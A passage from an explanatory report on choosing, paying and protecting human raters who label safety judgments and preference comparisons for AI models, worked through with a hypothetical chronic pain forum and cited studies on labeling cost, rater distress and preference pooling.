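Researchers can recruit a paid panel without permission from moderators. A survey platform can find people who say they have chronic pain, but most will never have visited the forum and won't know its rules or its long-running arguments about advice. Their labels can show how a reply might strike a newcomer in pain, but they are a poor substitute for members' labels for judging whether a reply fits the forum.

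Volunteers from the forum have the right background but may differ from the members who ignore the invitation. About one in ten of the people contacted for the r/ChangeMyView survey completed it. Suppose the pain forum invites 1,000 members, of whom 300 dislike replies that mention sleep diaries. If 60 of those 300 take part because the subject annoys them, and only 40 of the other 700 do, then 60% of the panel will dislike such replies, compared with 30% of the members invited. Doubling the number of invitations would produce a larger panel with the same error.

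The forum can detect part of this problem by comparing the volunteers' account ages and posting habits with those of all members, and it can then invite more of the members who are underrepresented. It can also describe the task neutrally, so that the invitation doesn't appeal mainly to people with a grievance. People who read without an account have no account age or posting history to compare, and a notice shown to every visitor is probably the only way to reach them.

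### When members disagree

One objection to choosing raters by identity is that it treats a group as uniform. Chance and colleagues raise this objection to studies that divide raters into an in-group and an out-group. One study they discuss compared white with non-white raters, which assumes that all people of color interpret hate in similar ways. Demographic traits also predict an individual's ratings poorly.

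The objection is decisive against hiring one member and treating that person's labels as the community's view, but it is weaker against recruiting members at all. The two local experts in Chicago disagreed with each other about aggression more often than the two students did, but they still noticed things that both students missed. A panel without members also has this problem, because it leaves out all of the community's competing views.

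Testing applicants' knowledge is one way to rely less on identity. The forum could ask what its common abbreviations mean, or why the rule on medical advice exists. It should not reject applicants for their views on whether a borderline reply is acceptable, because that would remove dissenters and make the community look more united than it is.

The forum also has to keep disagreement visible once labeling begins, because averages can hide it. When Munir and colleagues drew out raters' own experiences during a labeling task, the average harm rating for posts about gender barely changed (2.94 without this step and 2.88 with it), but the ratings became more spread out because some raters gave higher ratings and others gave lower ones. Each topic had at most ten posts, so the result is only suggestive.

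Each label should be stored with a code for the rater, what qualified that person to label, and, in close cases, a short reason for the choice. Raters also need a way to say they are unsure. *Pluralis* offered this option and required raters who used it to explain why in writing, which helps distinguish disagreement within a community from confusion about an item.

Discussion can reveal more of the reasons labelers disagree. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes consulting raters about their disagreements over hate speech. The conversations helped the raters understand one another, and the researchers learned how each person interpreted the labels. But members may defer to a confident speaker or a moderator, so the forum should collect everyone's labels privately before any discussion and record later changes as a separate set.

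Suppose 36 members judge the reply about a sleep diary, and 1 of 6 moderators, 6 of 15 frequent posters and 11 of 15 people who mostly read find it unacceptable. That is 18 of 36, so a majority label would depend on how the forum breaks ties. The separate counts suggest that readers mind such replies more than posters do, which the forum could not have learned from a panel of posters alone. This evidence is not conclusive, because a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in seven in the shuffling test. The forum should check for the same pattern in other replies of this kind before acting on it. Meanwhile, it should store the label as divided.

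## Working out cost, scale and the burden on raters

Once a project has decided whom to ask, it has to decide how many labels to collect. That number determines the cost and how many hours each person spends reading the material. A community has a limited number of members, so a project can run out of willing members before it runs out of money.

### Estimating the cost

The basic cost of labeling is the number of ratings multiplied by the time per rating and the hourly pay. For DICES-350, the set of chatbot conversations described earlier, Aroyo and colleagues collected 43,050 conversation ratings at a median of 120 seconds each. That comes to about 1,435 hours, or nearly 12 hours per rater. They do not report an hourly wage, but at $16 an hour, the minimum that the *ModelCitizens* researchers paid, the work would cost about $23,000.

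The real total was probably higher, because this estimate uses the median time per rating, while total time depends on the mean. A few very slow ratings raise the mean without moving the median. If the mean was 150 seconds, the work took about 1,794 hours and would cost $28,700. A project should therefore time its own pilot and budget from the mean.

Some of the work will also be unusable. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of their 123 raters for poor quality, which left 36,400 ratings. The estimated cost of each usable rating therefore rises from 53 to 63 cents. A project that expects to lose the same share has to collect 18% more ratings than it needs. The researchers looked for careless raters by counting how often each one took less than half, a third or a quarter of the median time. This test could wrongly flag forum members, who may recognize a bad reply at a glance.

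Shortening the form is an easy way to save money. DICES-350 raters answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, while *ModelCitizens* raters gave each post a single toxicity score. The 828 *ModelCitizens* raters spent about 25 to 28 minutes each. If that was their total time, a rating took about half a minute and cost 14 cents, and all 41,000 ratings cost about $6,000. The posts were probably also quicker to read than the DICES conversations, so the shorter form doesn't explain the whole difference.

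Recruitment platforms add a fee. Prolific, which supplied the *ModelCitizens* raters, usually charges companies 42.8% on top of participants' pay, and universities and non-profits 33.3%, according to its *Get expert human feedback, fast*. Prolific requires pay of at least $8 an hour and recommends at least $12. With the corporate fee, the $23,000 estimate for DICES-350 becomes about $33,000.

Specialists can cost far more. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, listed a median advertised rate for AI training work of $50 an hour on December 5, 2026, with a typical range of $35 to $150. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same site, lists median rates from $24 to $300 for law, medicine and finance, depending on the platform. Recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train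 Models* (2026). Workers may earn less than these advertised rates. The rates are also a poor guide to paying forum members, because recruiters do not usually search for experience like theirs.

If the pain forum pays a pharmacist $150 an hour to check 1,000 replies for danger, at two minutes each, the 33 hours of work will cost $5,000. The same hours from members paid $16 an hour would cost $533. The forum can afford a pharmacist if it asks the pharmacist only the questions that require one.

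### A few members or many outsiders

Suppose a project wants to estimate what share of members would call a particular reply a breach of the forum's rule. If it asks outsiders, the estimate can be wrong for two reasons. One is bias, the gap between the share of outsiders who see a breach and the share of members who do. Hiring more outsiders does not reduce it. The other is chance, because a different handful of raters would have given a different result. This error shrinks as the project adds raters. The expected squared error of the estimate is:

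bias² + variance ÷ number of raters

The variance measures how much individual labels differ. For yes-or-no labels it is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of people who say yes, so it peaks at 0.25 when opinion is evenly split.

Suppose five members cost as much as twenty outsiders, and the variance is 0.25 in both groups. If the members are an unbiased sample, their squared error is 0.25 ÷ 5, or 0.05. The outsiders' squared error is bias² + 0.25 ÷ 20, or bias² + 0.0125. The two errors are equal when bias² is 0.0375, so the bias is about 0.19. Outsiders therefore give the better estimate only if their views differ from members' by less than about 19 percentage points.

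The table gives this break-even point for other prices and budgets.

| Members | Outsiders for the same money | Break-even bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.06 |

Making outsiders cheaper helps only up to a point, because even an unlimited number of free outsiders would do worse than five members if the outsiders' bias exceeded 0.22. A larger budget favors members, because with 50 members little random error remains for extra outsiders to remove. Outsiders also need a smaller bias to match members on clear cases. If 90% of people agree about a reply, the variance is 0.09, and the break-even bias for five members against twenty outsiders falls to 0.12.

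In the invented pilot described earlier, instructed outsiders typically differed from members by 26 points, so five members would do better on average than twenty outsiders. But the whole gap came from replies about helpful habits, so outsiders could become the better value once the forum corrected its guideline.

The first row of the table applies when members and outsiders cost the same, so choosing outsiders saves nothing. *ModelCitizens*, for example, paid both groups at least $16 an hour and recruited both through Prolific. However, it covered only 8 of the 13 groups in its source dataset, partly because those eight were well represented on Prolific. Members of a single forum are much harder to find on a general platform.

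Community members become expensive when a project has to search for them. Suppose finding, screening and supporting 50 members costs $9,600, and each labels for four hours at $16 an hour. Recruitment adds $48 to each hour's cost, so members cost four times as much as outsiders who earn the same wage and need no search. If each member labels for 12 hours instead, recruitment adds only $16 an hour and members cost twice as much. Asking each member to do more therefore lowers the hourly cost but increases the burden on them.

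### Why bias matters more in training

The break-even points above apply to estimates for a single reply. A classifier learns from thousands of replies and in effect averages the labels of similar ones. Suppose the training data contains 40 similar replies that mention a harmless habit. Five members per reply supply 200 labels, and twenty outsiders per reply supply 800. With that many labels, random errors mostly cancel, and the break-even bias falls from 0.19 to 0.03.

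Errors that outsiders share do not cancel out. If outsiders read "advice" more literally than members do, they will do so on all 40 replies, and the classifier will learn the literal reading. Adding more outsiders, or more replies labeled by outsiders, would only reinforce that reading. In *ModelCitizens*, the classifier trained on outsiders' labels predicted members' labels slightly less well than the one trained on members' labels, which fits this account.

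The figure of 0.03 assumes that raters' errors are independent from one reply to the next. If the same five members label all 40 replies and one is unusually strict, that strictness affects every reply. A project should therefore spread its training replies among many members, even if each reply gets only a few ratings. This also reduces each member's work.

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) tested a similar choice between a few good labels and many weaker ones. The researchers priced good labels at $1 and weak ones at 10 cents, then fine-tuned models on different mixtures. With a budget of $64 or less, buying only weak labels worked best. Between $256 and $1,024, a mixture worked best, and above $1,024, buying only good labels did. The prices were arbitrary and the tasks were questions with correct answers, so a forum should not copy the thresholds. But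 label quality mattered more as the budget grew, which agrees with the calculation above.

### More replies or more ratings per reply

A project also has to choose between labeling more replies and collecting more ratings of each one. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, trace the usual three to five ratings per item to research on machine learning in general, not on evaluation. To test whether that number suits evaluation, they simulated one model whose answers followed the same distribution as human ratings and another whose answers were partly scrambled. They then checked how reliably they could identify the better model as they varied the number of items and the ratings per item. For each of the five datasets, at least one measure reliably identified it with 1,000 ratings or fewer in total, almost always with more than ten raters per item.

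The best way to divide a rating budget between items and raters per item depends on the purpose of the test. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend more items if only the majority label matters, and more raters per item if the range of opinion matters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could make comparisons between models more reproducible.

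These simulations treated the ratings of different items as independent, although one strict rater can affect many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this by tracking who gave each rating. On DICES-350, a test of how well a model matched the spread of opinion still needed only 1,000 ratings, but the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100. In a set of toxicity labels where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, comparing majority-vote accuracy required 2,500 ratings, up from 500.

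A thousand ratings from 100 raters cover only ten conversations. That may be enough to detect a model with 30% of its answers scrambled, as in this simulation, but ten conversations could not represent all the kinds of reply a forum's members care about. The pain forum might instead ask 20 members to rate each of 100 replies. At two minutes each, the 2,000 ratings would take 67 hours and cost about $1,070 in pay.

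*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reached a different conclusion with data on emotions in conversation. The study simulated 15 budgets for predicting how a panel would label items. Spreading ratings over more items beat concentrating them on fewer under all 15 budgets, and the advantage was statistically significant in 14. A second extra label on the same item improved predictions only 32% to 38% as much as the first. The goal was broad coverage, which is closer to the goal of a training set than to that of a comparison between two models. Together, these studies suggest collecting a few ratings on each of many replies for training, and many ratings on each of fewer replies for testing.

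A small community may not be able to afford a large panel for every item. *Who and What?* (2026) raises this concern about research groups with limited funding and suggests concentrating ratings on particular sets of items. Existing data can help identify the kinds of text where raters' backgrounds make the most difference.

### How many hours each person works

Suppose the pain forum wants three ratings for each of 10,000 replies. At two minutes per rating, the work takes 1,000 hours. At $16 an hour, it costs $16,000, or about $22,800 with Prolific's corporate fee. Split among 200 members, the work averages 5 hours each, but among 30 it averages 33 hours each, most of a working week. If one in ten people accepts, as in the r/ChangeMyView survey, recruiting 200 members takes about 2,000 invitations.

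Volunteers are unlikely to share the work evenly. For *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*, Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022) collected private activity logs from 126 Reddit forums. The busiest 10% of moderators did 68% of the work. If 200 members divided 1,000 hours of labeling that way, 20 of them would average 34 hours each and the other 180 less than two. Those 20 people would also have an outsized influence on the labels. A limit on hours per person would prevent both problems.

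Moderators already do a lot of unpaid work. Li and colleagues estimated that Reddit's moderators spent at least 466 hours a day on moderation in 2020. That was worth $3.4 million a year at $20 an hour, the median rate that American content moderators charged on a freelance marketplace. The true total was higher, because moderation logs leave out private messages and discussions among moderators. A companion paper, *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (2022), classified moderators' actions by how easily other people could notice them. Its daily counts imply that about 40% of human moderators' actions, mainly approving posts and comments, were practically invisible to ordinary members.

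A developer can easily underestimate how much work it is asking of moderators. If six moderators each judge 200 replies at two minutes apiece, each of them works for 6 hours and 40 minutes. The busiest tenth of moderators in the Reddit logs spent between 3 and 40 minutes a day on recorded actions, so for them the labeling would equal at least ten days of their usual recorded work. Volunteer labeling also has a cost that doesn't appear in a budget. If members did all 1,000 hours of labeling without pay, they would be donating work worth $20,000 at the rate Li and colleagues used.

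### Distress and warnings

Raters who work the same number of hours can bear very different burdens, because some material is much harder to read. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on people who label or moderate disturbing content. That research documents emotional burnout, changes in belief, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and secondary trauma, which is distress caused by exposure to other people's trauma.

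Qian and colleagues interviewed 23 people who design crowdwork tasks that can expose workers to distressing content. One recalled a worker who said the content had given him PTSD. Another noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn workers adequately, and suspected the workers were avoiding painful memories. These secondhand accounts from a small sample show that harm can occur, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

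Members may find it especially hard to read attacks on their own group. Goyal and colleagues limited their raters' exposure to toxic comments for this reason, but the measures they list concern the labels, not how raters felt. Replies on a pain forum are rarely as hostile as hate speech, but one that treats pain as imaginary could upset someone who has heard the same from a doctor. The forum could ask members and outsiders the same short question about distress after each session, compare their answers, and stop the work if necessary.

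Task designers disagree about how much to warn raters. Qian and colleagues interviewed several designers, some of whom thought an accurate task description was enough. Others added keywords such as "toxicity", gave a vague notice about sensitive material, or named the content and the emotions it might provoke. The designers mostly relied on personal judgment, and one assumed regular internet use had already hardened most crowdworkers to harmful content. Several worked for companies with guidelines on warnings, but one of these designers said nobody would face consequences for ignoring the guidelines.

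Some designers worried that detailed warnings could damage the data by influencing raters' answers or discouraging people from taking part. Others thought that prepared workers were more attentive and gave better answers. Qian and colleagues report these beliefs but did not test them.

A warning about upsetting content could skew the labels by driving away members who would object to it. Suppose 30 of 100 members would object to a certain kind of reply, and half of those 30 withdraw after reading the warning while everyone else stays. Only 15 of the remaining 85 members would then object, or 18%, down from 30%. But leaving out the warning would take away members' chance to refuse the content. A better solution is to sort replies into batches by how upsetting they are likely to be, so that members can skip the worst batch without leaving the project. The forum should record how many people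 skip it, because the labels from those who don't may understate members' objections.

Raters also need to be able to stop without losing money. One designer told workers that they could quit at any time without harm to their standing, but that those who quit would not be paid. Someone halfway through a two-hour task at $16 an hour would lose $16 by leaving. Paying for each completed reply avoids this. The forum should also ask people who leave early why they left. Another designer pointed out that the platform's feedback form appeared only at the end of the task, so anyone who left because the content was upsetting never saw it.

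### Whether protections work

Goyal and colleagues used several protections in their study of toxicity labels:

- A vendor recruited the raters and held their identity information, and the researchers received only labels with pseudonyms.
- The vendor gave an assurance that raters earned at least the local minimum wage.
- Comments that a toxicity classifier called Perspective scored above 0.6 made up 30% of the sample.
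- Raters could use a chatroom to discuss the task and support one another.
- The vendor told raters that their identity determined which pool they joined, and that their labels were for research.

The 30% cap limits the share of toxic comments a rater sees but not the total number. Someone who labels 150 comments would see about 45 likely toxic ones, and someone who labels 1,000 would see about 300. A project that wants to limit exposure needs a cap on each person's total as well.

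The cap also depends on the classifier, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that it makes mistakes. They cite earlier research in which Perspective tended to give higher toxicity scores to comments in African American English. The filter could therefore remove harmless comments by members of a group while letting through attacks on them. On the *ModelCitizens* test set, Perspective agreed with members' labels on 58.6% of posts. Since about 40% of posts in the dataset were toxic, a filter that called every post harmless would have done about as well. Those posts were synthetic and may have been unusually hard to classify, so Perspective may be more accurate on ordinary news comments. The result is still a reason to test a filter against members' labels before relying on it to protect members.

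The other protections are harder to assess. A chatroom may reduce isolation, but raters who discuss particular comments there could influence one another's labels. *ModelCitizens* gave raters content warnings and a guide to mental health resources, but did not report whether these reduced distress. Qian and colleagues say it is unclear whether platforms' warning tools meaningfully support workers' well-being.

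Qian and colleagues describe more specific measures that researchers have proposed for people who view disturbing material, including blurring images, showing them in gray, muting sound, and playing Tetris afterwards to disrupt visual flashbacks. Most of these would do little for someone reading text. Qian and colleagues consider resilience training, trauma therapy and workplace support programs effective, but note that crowdworkers can rarely use them. For a text project, the most dependable protection is to reduce the amount of upsetting material each person sees. Shorter sessions, a limit on total exposure and paid breaks would help, and a project can check that it has kept to them.

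### Consent and privacy

The DICES consent form shows how much a company can ask raters to accept. Google could keep de-identified data indefinitely and use or share it for any purpose, including by publishing the labels. With raters' consent, it could also collect sensitive information about their race, religion, sexual orientation or health. Raters had to keep any information Google gave them during the study confidential for five years. They could withdraw at any time without penalty and ask Google to delete data linked to their personal information, but Google could keep data that did not identify them.

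Similar terms would be a poor fit for the pain forum. A confidentiality rule could stop members from discussing difficult replies with the rest of the forum, even though the forum's own rule is at issue. Joining the panel would also reveal that a person probably has chronic pain. Members should know before they start who will see their labels, whether the developer will publish them, and what happens if they change their minds. Deleting a label from a dataset doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

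Removing names may not protect people in a small panel. Suppose the developer publishes each rater's age band, gender and diagnosis, and there are five age bands, two genders and six diagnoses, or 60 possible combinations. If 30 members are spread among these at random, about three in five will be the only person with their combination, and someone who knows them from the forum might recognize them. The developer could publish broader categories, or leave out the personal details and let researchers apply to use them. Someone other than the developer could keep the list of names, as in the study by Goyal and colleagues.

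### The burden on hired workers

Hiring outside workers to do the labeling shifts the burden to them. The 10,000 replies still take 1,000 hours to rate, and some of the workers will have chronic pain themselves. Training 200 workers for an hour each adds another 200 hours and $3,200 in pay. The forum could train 30 workers for $480 instead, but each would then read upsetting material for 33 hours.

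Hired workers can also earn less than the advertised rate. On Prolific, every participant receives the same payment for a task, however long it takes. Prolific uses the median completion time to check that pay meets its hourly minimum. If a task pays exactly the $8 minimum at the median time, everyone who takes longer earns less than $8 an hour. Careful readers and people who need breaks are likely to be among them. A project could avoid this by basing pay on the time a slower rater needs.

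The work can also be insecure. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes an AI training workforce that includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and people with second jobs. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a writer who had to install monitoring software to get such a job. Her project paused after two days, and a supervisor canceled it a few days later. Like most of the workers in the article, she used a pseudonym for fear of retaliation. One article cannot show how common such treatment is, but people who depend on the income may find it hard to refuse upsetting work or complain about it.

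A project should therefore record hours, pay, exposure to upsetting material and how many people leave early, for both members and hired workers. Suppose the forum gives 700 of the 1,000 hours to 70 hired workers and trains each of them for an hour. The members' hours fall from 1,000 to 300, but the total rises to 1,070, and each hired worker does 11 hours, including training. Those workers need the same warnings, exposure limits and right to stop with pay as the members.

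## Collecting comparisons between model responses

Comparisons are harder to interpret than the safety labels discussed so far, because raters can have many reasons for preferring one reply to another. Suppose a member of the pain forum writes that she feels isolated, and the assistant drafts two replies. One is warm and invites her to the forum's weekly chat, but gives the wrong day. The other is curt but gives the right day. A rater who picks the warm reply may be applying the forum's norms, may like friendly writing, or may have missed the mistake, and the recorded choice is the same in each case. Raters also tend to be in a hurry, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

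The forum's rule against unsolicited medical advice does not help to rank these two replies, because both obey it. This will happen often. If 10% of the assistant's drafts break the rule and the developer pairs drafts at random, both replies obey it in 81% of pairs, both break it in 1%, and exactly one breaks it in 18%. Hired workers who have only the rule can use it to decide only that last 18%. They judge the rest by their own taste, so the developer unintentionally collects outsiders' personal views.

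With a longer guideline, workers could rank permitted replies, for instance by putting accuracy before warmth and warmth before brevity. But members would first have to agree on that order, and it may differ between kinds of post. Written rules therefore replace members' judgment less well in comparisons than in safety labels.

### From choices to scores

Developers usually connect a reward model's scores to raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry model:

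P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. If 70% of raters prefer A, the best-fitting lead is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the probabilities, so a score on its own does not show whether a reply is acceptable.

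Direct preference optimization uses the same formula. In place of a reward model's score, it takes the probability that the model in training gives a reply, divides it by the probability that the original model gave it, and takes the logarithm. Suppose training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. The two ratios are 2 and ½, their logarithms differ by 1.39, and the formula predicts that 80% of raters prefer A. If fewer than 80% actually chose A, further training reduces A's advantage. (Developers usually multiply the difference by a constant that controls how far the model moves from the original. Here the constant is 1.)

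### Pooling members and outsiders

Both methods fit a single set of scores to everyone's choices, so the result depends on who the labelers are. Suppose 70% of forum members prefer reply A to reply B, but only 40% of outsiders do. If members supply one tenth of the comparisons, A wins 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 40%, or 43%, of them, so the model learns to favor B even though most members prefer A.

| Members' share of the comparisons | Share preferring A | Best-fitting lead for A |
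|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | −0.41 |
| One tenth | 43% | −0.28 |
| One third | 50% | 0 |
| One half | 55% | 0.20 |
| All | 70% | 0.85 |

Members must supply more than a third of the comparisons before the model favors A. The developer could instead give members' choices extra weight, but if members supply only a tenth of the comparisons, each of their choices would have to count more than 4.5 times as much as an outsider's. A few unusual members could then sway the model. If the aim is to follow members' preferences, it is simpler to train only on their comparisons, provided there are enough of them.

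Direct preference optimization has the same problem. In the version above, training on the mixed pool would multiply the model's odds of writing A instead of B by about 0.75, while training on members' choices alone would multiply them by 2.3. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues more generally that pooled comparisons do not reveal a neutral human preference, because the scores depend on whom the developer sampled and how the method combines their choices.

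The developer also cannot infer each group's preferences from the pooled choices. A 43% share for A could come from members and outsiders who disagree, or from two groups that both split 43 to 57. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that it is impossible to identify the different types of rater from pairwise choices without information about the raters. If the forum stores each rater's details with the comparison, as it should for other labels, the developer can check whether the groups differ before combining their choices.

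Even a model trained only on members' choices would go against the 30% of members who prefer B. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that averaging preferences suppresses minority views, and that models should adapt to each user instead. That may suit a private assistant, but one that posts a single public reply for the whole forum has to give everyone the same answer.

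### Making the candidates differ

Raters can express a preference only if the replies they compare differ in the relevant way. Suppose community members prefer replies that include a question about what kind of help the person wants, but only 5% of the assistant's drafts include one. If the developer draws four drafts independently, the set has a 19% chance of containing at least one with the question. In the other 81% of sets, members have to choose among replies that lack it.

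For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 3,000 in each country. Each person picked one of four responses to each of 20 everyday requests, such as for travel ideas or writing help. Three responses expressed different values, and the fourth was the ordinary answer of a Llama model. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all of them leaned toward the same values, and their answers matched only 41% of participants' preference scores.

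That 41% probably overstates people's dissatisfaction. The main analysis excluded every case in which a participant chose the ordinary Llama answer, which happened 35% of the time in India and 61% in the United States. Many people were apparently content with the ordinary answer, at least when the alternatives were three short responses written to illustrate a value.

Researchers usually produce candidate responses by running a model several times with some randomness. When GPT-4o answered "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times this way, it began every answer with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. Zhang and colleagues instead used what they call negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They asked the model, in a single prompt, to write four responses "that represent diverse values". GPT-4o's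 new set included an offer to talk through the task the user was avoiding and a suggestion to try five minutes of it first.

To see whether this helped with training, Zhang and colleagues tried to steer models toward each of four values:

- Traditional values stress religion, family and authority.
- Secular-rational values stress reason and individual autonomy.
- Survival values stress economic and physical security.
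- Self-expression values stress tolerance and a say in public decisions.

The researchers took 5,463 training prompts from PRISM, an earlier set of conversations about values. For each prompt, GPT-4o chose the candidate response closest to the target value. The researchers trained Llama models on those choices, then had GPT-4o compare the trained model's answers with the original model's on 608 new prompts. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter Llama model won after training with direct preference optimization. A result of 50% means training had no effect.

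| Target value | Candidates from one model, drawn independently | Candidates from 21 models, drawn independently | Candidates from one model, told to vary them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Varied candidates from one model worked better than independent candidates from 21 models. Across three fine-tuning methods and two sizes of Llama, win rates with varied candidates ranged from 54.6% to 95.8%, wider than the "around 70-90%" in the paper's text. Putting ten examples in the prompt instead of training the model was less reliable. With this method, the smaller Llama won only 42.8% of the time for survival values, worse than the original model.

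This experiment used no human raters. GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and scored the results, so the win rates measure how well a model can learn GPT-4o's interpretation of each value. This is a fair test of whether the candidates carry enough information, but not of whether people would notice or like the change. The four values are also much broader than a forum's norms. When the pain forum generates candidates, it should specify the differences it cares about, such as whether a reply includes a question, a personal experience or a suggestion to see a doctor.

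The mix of candidates can also change which reply gets the highest score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses as a Borda count does, by their average success against all the others. Suppose 60% of members rank three replies in the order A, B, C and 40% in the order B, C, A, and the developer collects equal numbers of comparisons for each pair. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins only 40% of its comparisons with A but all of those with C, for an average of 70%. B therefore gets the top score although most members prefer A. Without C among the candidates, A would have scored highest. A developer who generates many weak variants of one reply can distort the scores in this way.

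### What the Community Alignment dataset contains

Zhang and colleagues used varied candidate responses to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. A labeling company recruited 3,603 raters in the same five countries and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. In the first turn of each conversation, raters chose among three varied responses and one ordinary one. In later turns, they wrote their own prompts and chose among four varied responses. At least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on a single prompt.

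The dataset's raters were hired individuals, not members of organized communities as its name might suggest, and were instructed to rely "solely on your own opinion and personal preferences". They had no community's rules to apply, and the researchers did not test whether they belonged to any group with shared norms. The dataset is a useful example of how to collect members' own comparisons, but it cannot show how members and instructed outsiders would differ.

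Choosing the best of four responses is efficient because one choice gives three pairs for training, with the chosen response beating each of the others. But four responses form six pairs, and the choice does not show how the three rejected responses rank among themselves.

### Tuning models on different groups' feedback

If raters' backgrounds affect their preferences, models trained on different groups' feedback should behave differently. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five responses to prompts related to gender and rated each one on five traits, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The responses came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy.

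These raters scored responses one at a time on a five-point scale. The researchers later paired the responses and counted the higher-rated one in each pair as preferred. Since each person saw only five randomly drawn responses, the two scores in a pair probably often came from different people. The worse response could then be counted as preferred because its rater was more lenient.

For each contrast, the researchers took equal numbers of ratings from the two groups and tuned seven models on each group's ratings using direct preference optimization. GPT-4o-mini then scored the tuned models' answers. The table gives the average differences on a scale of 0 to 100.

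| Feedback compared | Trait | Difference in the tuned models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +4.9 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +4.6 |
| Women's minus men's | Toxicity | −3.5 |

All three differences were statistically significant, so the source of the feedback affected the models. The effects were modest, like the gain from members' labels in the *ModelCitizens* classifiers. They were also smaller than readers may expect from the reported differences between the raters. Ali and colleagues write that men rated responses "18% less toxic" than women did, but that figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82. It means men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower, not that their average score was 18% lower.

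The results for emotional awareness are harder to interpret. Conservative and Black raters saw more emotional awareness in the original responses than liberal and white raters did, yet the models tuned on their feedback scored lower on it. Perhaps these raters valued responses that GPT-4o-mini does not rate as emotionally aware. If so, the model tuned on Black raters' feedback might still seem emotionally aware to Black readers. The experiment shows which model came closer to GPT-4o-mini's standard, but Ali and colleagues did not ask the groups to judge the tuned models, so it can't show which one served its own group better.

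Ali and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini against two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement. With so few responses, the true rate could plausibly be between about 75% and 95%. Random scoring errors would mostly make differences between models harder to detect. But if GPT-4o-mini favored a style that one group's feedback encouraged, the errors could produce a gap of four or five points on their own. A forum that tunes a model on members' comparisons should have other members judge the result.

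The experiments also compared ways of handling disagreement between raters, which occurred on about 85% of responses. Keeping every rating reduced the models' toxicity scores by 24.2 points, and averaging the ratings of each response reduced them by 22.9. Taking the majority rating reduced them by 15.8 points, and using only responses on which all raters agreed reduced them by 3.9. Keeping every rating provides more training data than taking a majority, which may explain part of its advantage. But averaging did nearly as well, even though it leaves one rating per response, as majority voting does. Majority voting therefore seems to discard useful information about how strongly people object.

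### Outside raters with a community profile

*CommunityBench* is closer to the developer's second arrangement, because its three paid raters used a written profile of a community to judge pairs of responses. Each profile described a Reddit forum's identity, values and way of talking. The raters considered each response's stance, tone and relevance to the question, then chose A, B or a tie. They earned about $15 an hour and could skip upsetting material without penalty.

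GPT-4o, rather than the communities, wrote these profiles from each forum's 50 most popular posts and from leading comments in individual discussions. Such a profile can describe style, which a rule usually does not, so it can help raters choose between two permitted replies. But it describes what gets attention on a forum, and members might not accept it as a statement of their norms. The instructions also did not tell raters how to choose when one response had the right stance and the other had the right tone.

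The researchers used the human choices to check whether language models could replace the raters. Three models each picked a winner, and their majority verdict matched the human label on 97% of the pairs the raters had marked as a win and 90% of those marked as ties. This shows that people and models read the profiles in much the same way, but because no community members judged these pairs, it does not show that either would choose what members prefer.

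Another part of *CommunityBench* used votes that Reddit users had cast on real comments. Given a forum's profile and about four comments, the best of 17 language models picked the most popular comment only 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Votes are an imperfect record of members' preferences, since early comments may collect more of them and non-members can vote. Stronger models also now exist. Still, the result suggests that a reader can apply a profile consistently and be a poor judge of what a community likes.

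Models did better when they read the raw conversations instead of a summary, and outside raters might too. For the pain forum, a hired worker could learn more from a dozen real exchanges in which members explain which reply they preferred than from a paragraph describing the forum as "supportive but direct".

### Wording the question

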